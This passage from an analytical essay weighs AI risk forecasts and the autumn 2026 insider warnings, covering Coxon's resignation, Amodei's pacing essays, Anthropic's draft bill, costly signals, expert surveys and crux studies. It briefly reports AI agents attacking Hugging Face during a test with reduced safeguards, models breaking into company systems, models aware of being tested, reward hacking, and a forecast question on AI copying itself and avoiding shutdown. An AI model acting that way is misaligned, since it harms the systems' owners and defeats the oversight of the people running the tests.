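| Amodei on biological attacks, 2023 | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | hit on computer tests; too early for beginners in the laboratory | no known attack |
| National Cyber Security Centre on cyberattacks, 2024 | January 2026 | hit | more attacks, but AI's share is unknown |
| Researchers on reward hacking, 2016 | none | hit | real but small |

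The warnings about abilities have been more accurate, but not always right. Hinton's predictions about both abilities and jobs were too early, and the biology trial shows that a model's high test score can overstate what it enables a person to do.

The harms also differ in how many people have to act before anyone gets hurt. For AI to swing an election, voters have to see a fake and believe it. For AI to replace radiologists, hospitals, insurers and regulators all have to change what they do. A cyberattack needs only an attacker and a target with poor defences, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them. The warnings were most clearly wrong about harms that required many people to act. This is what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, but that account is least reassuring about harms that don't depend on wide adoption, such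 as cyberattacks. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a forecaster who has predicted AI's abilities well deserves more trust about hacking than about unemployment.

### Delayed, prevented or invisible

One answer to Hanania from people who still expect serious harm is that the effects are delayed. *The pause before the gale* reports that only about 10% of firms were regularly using AI in late 2025, and Garicano expects bottlenecks such as clinical trials to hold back even very capable systems. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, so a few years without serious harm since ChatGPT's release are weak evidence that it won't come later.

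The answer "not yet" can be tested only if the person who gives it says where or when the effects should appear. Otherwise it could excuse any forecast indefinitely. If slow adoption is what protects jobs, then jobs should disappear soonest in the occupations that have adopted AI fastest, and programming is the obvious one to check. Garicano saw no big drop there in early 2026, but the figures for computer science graduates point the other way, so the question is still undecided.

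Anyone who gives this answer also concedes that institutions have more time to prepare, at least for harms that depend on adoption.

Safeguards may have prevented some of the harm, which would be the preparedness paradox again, but they can't be the main reason why beginners were not making viruses in mid-2025. This is unusually easy to test for AI, because researchers can switch the safeguards off. When they did so in the laboratory trial, the beginners with AI still finished no more often than the others. Safeguards can't explain the calm after GPT-2 either, since anyone could download the full model from November 2019. Meta's more powerful LLaMA models, released in 2023, also spread freely, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence that anybody had used them to sway voters on a large scale.

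*Generative Propaganda* suggests that fear of lawsuits keeps consultants from making deceptive fakes. If so, existing law has prevented some harm. A political consultant who cloned President Biden's voice in 2024 to discourage people from voting was fined $6 million. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could repeat the test with its usual safeguards in a properly sealed network and publish how the results differ.

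The remaining answer is that the worst harms are rare and that ordinary years show no sign of them. Suppose one hypothesis is that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and another is that it carries none. Four years without a catastrophe have a 92% chance under the first hypothesis and a 100% chance under the second. A person who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 48%, barely lower than before. If the first hypothesis had been a yearly risk of 30%, four years without a catastrophe would have had only a 24% chance, and she should have lowered its probability from 50% to 19%.

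The arithmetic is sound, but it makes such a warning almost impossible to test. Someone who predicts a 2% yearly risk can see decades pass without a disaster and have little reason to change her mind, even if she made the 2% up. This defense works only for modest estimates, not for a claim that disaster was likely by now. To make her warning testable, she has to name smaller events that should come first if she is right, as Marta did with her $10 billion incident.

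## How much weight do warnings from inside the AI industry deserve?

Very few people can examine an AI model before its release, and most of them work for the company that built it. In autumn 2026 several of these insiders warned the public within a few days of one another, and critics accused their companies of using the warnings to make money.

### From September to November 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety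 work was too weak for the competitive pressure they face, but did not call it fake. He said researchers carry on despite the hazards because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. The next day Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, said Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence.

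On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he feared what an equally disobedient but more capable group of agents could do within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

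1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

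The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. According to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), President Trump said on 13 September that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. The next day he called the matter "a hoax". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

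Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing a law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them as risk assessments from the start of training, mandatory tests with the power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model may help build the next one, and a ban on models whose abilities have outgrown their safety measures. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

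### What insiders can see

Outsiders depend on AI companies for much of what they know about dangerous incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during security tests, and in September Anthropic disclosed another such case. Employees also work with models the public has not seen. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact" of the work. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

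Insiders can also see how much of the research AI does. In June Amodei wrote that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. Outsiders can't easily check this, and writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research. But someone who watches the research every day should notice if it speeds up.

This knowledge bears mostly on the speed premise. An engineer at Anthropic has no special insight into how quickly Congress can act or whether society could recover from a disaster. Insiders also know better than others where AI stands today, but extinction would depend on systems that nobody has built yet, and insiders have to guess how those will develop. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later, and outsiders can judge that nearly as well as he can.

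Evaluators with real access would make the public less dependent on the companies' word. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs. Amodei compares them to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

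### Who chooses this work

People who fear AI are more likely than others to choose a career in making it safe. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 qualified researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%, for an average of 5.6%. If half of the worried researchers go into AI safety but only one in twenty of the others do, the field will have 100 worried people and 40 calm ones. Their average estimate will be about 15%, although none of them has learned anything new.

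In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates name such a practice because they want the job and know that Anthropic looks for people who share its values. If so, the staff may look more united than they are.

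Selection also reduces the number of worried people inside AI companies. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence will not apply to a company that is trying to, and Coxon left such a company. Those who stay usually have to believe the danger is manageable or a rival would handle it worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger across a whole company.

Some of the people giving warnings were hired to make AI more capable, a job people are unlikely to take out of fear. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the employees' open letter of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The tendency of worried people to choose safety work explains their concern less well than it explains Hubinger's.

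Colleagues also pick up one another's assumptions, which can encourage AI development as well as alarm about it. Coxon said that people at Anthropic justified pushing ahead partly through what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

Believing that one's work will decide the fate of humanity is also flattering. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI*, adds that such talk raises an AI company's value by making it look like strategic infrastructure. But hope about AI is just as flattering as fear of it. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and an engineer who agrees can see their work as momentous without believing that AI could cause extinction.

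### Who gains from a warning, and who from silence

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, suspects regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling the companies that they don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that they face massive liability if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the companies "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell security products.

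These accusations do not fit together well. If Sacks is right that the companies fear enormous lawsuits, then they think serious damage is possible, which is roughly what they are telling the public. Trump, who thinks the danger is a hoax, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. If the rules could do that, it is hard to see what the companies would gain by inventing the danger.

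The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a more consistent argument that only rich companies could afford compulsory testing, so smaller ones would have to leave the market. In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this by proposing that the law apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. But a company trying to join that group would still have to pay for testing.

Insiders can also benefit from staying silent. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Many employees also own shares, so they stand to lose a great deal if voters decide that AI is too dangerous to build. When Anthropic went public, some current and former staff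 were free to sell about $26 billion of shares immediately, Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* reports. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to more fear in private. If that is generally true, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, but it is one man's account of private conversations.

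It isn't clear whether frightening talk helps or hurts a share price. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus for investors, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. Investors still bought $93.5 billion worth of shares. This warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk.

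Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. These objections are a better reason not to let Amodei write the rules than to doubt him about the danger.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

A warning is better evidence that the speaker means it if the speaker loses something by giving it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers could use a university degree to identify able people even if students learned nothing useful, as long as able people found the degree easier to earn. Likewise, the expected loss from giving a warning has to deter insincere speakers more than sincere ones.

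Suppose anyone who speaks out gets attention worth $50,000, and a person who really fears a disaster also values the chance of preventing it at $500,000. If speaking out is free, both she and someone who only pretends to fear the disaster will do it, but if it costs $200,000, only she will.

Sincere people can still be wrong. Suppose that 60% of the researchers in a certain job would believe in a grave danger if it were real, and 30% would believe in it even if it were not. If giving a warning means giving up so much money that only believers do it, a warning from one of these researchers is twice as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise a listener's estimate of the danger's probability from 10% to about 18%. If the warning costs nothing, all the believers may give it, and so may half of the others because it is good for business. A warning is then only about 1.2 times as likely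 if the danger is real (80% against 65%), and the estimate should rise only to 12%. In this example, a larger sacrifice could not raise the ratio above 2, because giving up money does not improve a person's reasons for believing in the danger.

#### Coxon's shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there receive their first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. If he had stayed, he would have received the shares in early November, shortly before the public sale. He also said he was leaving the industry, which means giving up the jobs he is best qualified for.

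He did not lose everything. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused, and his post had more than 115 million views within two days. Some people would value an audience of that size more than the shares he gave up, but someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and had both. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, and it rules out the simplest version of the charge that the warnings are marketing. It is much weaker evidence about how likely the disaster is.

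#### What the companies gave up

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected a heavy loss, though a share price can rise on one morning for many reasons. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if they became expensive.

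The six-week delay is a greater sacrifice, since a competitor can use the time. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of over a month to protect a new model from theft. If this is the same delay, it was partly meant to protect Anthropic's own property. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it kept its promise to give evaluators access.

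OpenAI paused the training of its most capable model for just over two weeks. Altman also said that selling shares in 2026 would be inadvisable, citing safety concerns. The sale might have raised at least $60 billion, according to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). Postponing the sale appears to have been the costliest act of the autumn, but the article acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway.

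Sacks asks why the companies do not stop. A sincere company might prefer everybody slowing down to everybody racing, and still think that slowing down alone would be the worst outcome. It would then do little by itself and ask for a law. But an insincere company could ask for the same law if it expected the law to fail, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown when Amodei wrote his second essay.

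Lobbying is a better test than essays, because a company that lobbies for a strict law may get one. In October, reporters obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Amodei had described his swarm of agents as 6 to 12 months away, and a judge might well decide that a danger that far off is not imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

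Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for.

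Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October and said it went further than anything other leading companies had done, although he thought a competing bill was stronger. By the end of November he was harsher. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must now judge Anthropic by its actions, and that it has supported only one federal bill, which did not do what Amodei's essay recommends. He proposes that someone write the strict bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.

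#### A letter that was free to sign

The employees' letter of July 2026 had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, together about three-quarters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the letter, that Amodei signed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

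Employees risk very little by signing a statement that their own chief executive has signed, and some may have felt awkward about refusing. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously, which was even less risky. The letter is evidence that concern is respectable at these companies, but it doesn't show how many of the signatories would give up anything because of that concern.

### New evidence or a new position?

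Warnings that respond to evidence should become stronger when the evidence does. Musk called for a pause in 2023 and agrees with one now, so a listener can learn little from his support in September about what had changed. Amodei changed his mind. He writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to make later models safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger.

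Outsiders can check some of this. METR confirmed the main facts about the attack on Hugging Face, and AI's abilities did grow faster than most forecasters expected. Amodei was also writing about the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic had a product to sell.

However, Anthropic's position changed over the same period. In 2023 it was a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Karpf notes that it was winning the race by September 2026. A general slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself presents coordination as a way for companies to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

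His argument about 2023 explains why researchers could not have used the extra time well, but it leaves out lawmakers, who could have. The European Union was writing its AI Act then and would probably have welcomed another year.

The support of Amodei's rivals is some evidence against the cynical reading, since companies that are behind should resist a rule that keeps them there. But Gomez's charge of a cartel would also explain their support, because all the large companies might gain at the expense of small ones. If Anthropic loses its lead, it will be easier to tell whether Amodei's worry is convenient or follows the evidence. He should lose interest in slowing down if it is convenient, but if it follows the evidence, he should keep asking for a slowdown as long as the incidents continue, and ask less urgently if they stop.

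### How many independent voices are there?

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*), and Coxon worked at both companies. When people at the two companies agree, it may be partly because of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more it is repeated.

Statisticians can put a figure on the problem. If n people make estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

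effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for the people who signed the letter. If it were 0.2, the 1,134 signatories would provide about as much evidence as five independent people, and another thousand signatures would barely change that. Even at 0.05, they would count as only about 20. One well-informed person who reached the same conclusion on different grounds could add more evidence than hundreds more colleagues.

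A fair count should also include informed people who are not alarmed, such as Huang and Gomez. They also have commercial interests. Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

### What larger groups of experts believe

Surveys also gather views from outside the leading companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to question 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI and gave their reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and could then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group. But the answers are no longer independent after the first round, because the experts have read one another's.

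The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The experts still put five risks above 10% if companies and governments took practical precautions.

These numbers are less frightening than they first appear, because an event could count as a catastrophe by causing more than $100 billion in losses, as Hurricane Katrina did. The other thresholds were more than a million deaths or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they describe the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

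The answers are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The experts may have meant that the risks overlap heavily, so that one disaster would count under several headings. Otherwise they were predicting that a catastrophe is very likely by 2030, which few of them would probably say if asked directly.

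People who volunteer for three rounds of questions about the dangers of AI probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. Surveys with broader or differently chosen samples give lower figures, although they ask about a much worse outcome. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median published researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction this century, which was the AI experts' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

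| Who | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | human extinction | 2036 | above 10% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar loss of power | no date | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | human extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |

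Hubinger's figure is at least twice that of the typical published researcher and more than 25 times that of the typical superforecaster, even though his deadline is much earlier. The older surveys came before the events that alarmed Amodei, which may explain part of the difference. The superforecasters also badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their 0.4% may be too low.

The remaining difference could come from what insiders know or from who becomes an insider. A company could find out by asking new employees for their estimates on their first day and again a year later. If what they see at work is frightening, their estimates should rise more than those of similar researchers elsewhere. If they were already that worried when they arrived, their alarm should be given little more weight than before they joined.

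## What evidence would show that a warning is calibrated?

Estimates of the danger from AI differ so widely that some of them must be badly wrong, but a decade without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about which. Suppose Anna gives a catastrophe from AI this decade a 10% chance and Ben gives it 1%. If none happens, Ben will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Anna 90%, so the evidence favours him by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should then think it 52% likely that Ben's figure is the better one.

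A careful judge might want odds of 20 to 1 against Anna before dismissing her. That would take 32 independent uneventful results of this kind, or 320 years if each takes a decade. A single catastrophe would favour Anna by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

Anna could build a record faster by forecasting other dangers, such as dam failures and epidemics. If she gave each of these disasters a 10% chance and one in ten happened, she would be calibrated about dams and epidemics, but Ben could still say that AI is different.

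### The forecasts of 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected such estimates from superforecasters and experts, who argued in teams and revised their answers over several months. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI would be the cause:

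| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' forecasts for extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200. The groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, so their records don't show which group to believe about 2100.

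Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The people who did this best gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 3% instead of 12%. But that group was only five people, and skill at predicting other people's answers may have little to do with skill at forecasting the end of the century. Superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts.

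Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern could also be reasonable, because someone who fears systems that nobody has built yet should expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary. The same participants also overestimated how worried the others were, which is harder to explain that way.

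The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in May and June 2026, this time using its LEAP panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives a catastrophe of the same size a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The figure is 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even this is below the 12% given in 2022, although AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. The 2022 experts included researchers who specialise in threats to humanity.

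The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely than extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, the group that considers extinction least likely, gave 70%.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think all three fail for human extinction.

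One way to check a warning's calibration is to compare the stated risk with how often harm occurred in similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, but AI has no comparable set of cases. We can learn nothing from past extinctions of animals or the Industrial Revolution about whether someone will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low estimate of risk, but only for today's AI.

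Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls with size, and can work out how large an impact it would take to ruin harvests worldwide. But AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

The last way is to trust a forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. By their calculation, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for an evaluator using the Brier score to have a 95% chance of seeing the better one come out ahead. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the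 probability given to whatever happened, each would need about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also penalises understating a risk without limit, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to state the higher figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor call what remains "feelings dressed up as numbers", and add that officials turn the numbers back into vague fears. The press can make this worse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could kill millions. The Delphi survey it was reporting also counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, even with no deaths.

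#### The number behind a refusal

Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy because they make people accountable. If forecasters state probabilities, others can see who is regularly right about AI. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so had an interest in the answer, but a further argument doesn't depend on any track record.

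A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose officials could spend $1 billion to remove a danger that would cost $10 trillion. If they decline because the danger is too unlikely, they are treating its probability as less than 1 in 10,000. They may never write this figure down, which makes it harder to challenge. But they might also decline because they doubt the measure would work, so an outsider can't always infer that probability from the decision.

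Narayanan and Kapoor rely on rough estimates too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain.

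The reply works against anyone who claims to do without estimates, but it doesn't make any particular estimate accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they do object when a government restricts people's freedom because of a figure that nobody can justify to those affected. The tournament's 3% is good evidence of what a group of experts believed in 2022, but weak evidence of how large the danger is. Both sides see a use for forecasts of nearer events, which people can check.

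### Nearer events

Suppose the worried view gives an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the sceptical view gives it 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried view by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptical view by 2 to 1, because the sceptical view gave that result 80% and the worried view gave it 40%. If there were several independent events with these same forecasts, three that happened would favour the worried view by 27 to 1, and five that didn't would favour the sceptical view by 32 to 1. Two or three years of such forecasts could therefore provide strong evidence for either view.

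The two views have to disagree about the event. The disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is a poor way to test experts against superforecasters, because their forecasts of 62% and 70% are nearly the same. The event also has to be relevant to the larger danger, since someone who is right about benchmark scores can still be wrong about extinction. Once the tournament's questions about 2030 have answers, the Forecasting Research Institute intends to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

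Engineers have long studied rare disasters through smaller events. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident into separate failures. In a simplified example, suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, its backup also fails once in 100, and the containment leaks once in 10. If these failures are independent, all three will happen together once in 100,000 attempts. An engineer can use the records of ordinary pumps to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. The estimate will be far too low if one cause, such as a flood, can disable both pumps.

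This is harder for AI, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, though experts have not agreed on what that is.

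### The search for cruxes

The most thorough attempt to find nearer events that matter to both sides is an eight-week project from April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

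By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, but opinions had barely moved. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said.

The participants and organisers also collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and everyone estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of a catastrophe. These are some of the median answers, with W for the worried group and S for the sceptics:

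| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | W 25%, S 1% | W 25%, S 1% | W 23%, S 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | W 20%, S 3% | W 6%, S 0.1% | W 32%, S 0.1% |
| Superforecasters put extinction from AI at 5% or more | W 30%, S 5% | W 28%, S 1% | W 17%, S 0.02% |
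| Two major powers are at war for a year | W 11.5%, S 2% | W 40%, S 0.2% | W 19%, S 0.12% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | W 5%, S 0.25% | W 17%, S 1.3% | W 23%, S 0.1% |
| The American economy has grown by 4% a year since 2023 | W 25%, S 10% | W 25%, S 0.1% | W 25%, S 0.1% |

If evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off, the result will favour the worried group's forecast by 25 to 1. Yet the sceptics would raise their estimate of a catastrophe only to 1%, because many of them think killing everyone would still be very difficult. This was one of the best cruxes the project found. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

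The sceptics could hardly have expected to change their estimates much. By the rule Carlsmith applies to future worry, a person who puts a risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. The sceptics would not react at all if the safety researchers became calmer. Relying on trusted people may be reasonable, since one who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, but it also makes it easy for the members of each group to keep agreeing with one another.

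Neither faster economic growth nor a law requiring tests before release would change the median estimate in either group. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems also mattered little. AI's successes in mathematics since then are strong evidence for the speed premise, but these participants had already said that such progress would not settle their dispute about extinction.

The answers were sometimes unstable. The worried group would lower its estimate to 17% after two deadly events, perhaps because it expects governments to react. Earlier, when participants had spent only ten minutes on a similar question, the group had raised its estimate to 37%. The organisers also chose all 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and found most of the worried ones through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

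The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. They differed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics' date is right, even slow institutions would have more than four centuries to adapt, so much of this dispute is about the speed and lag premises.

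#### Interviews that branch

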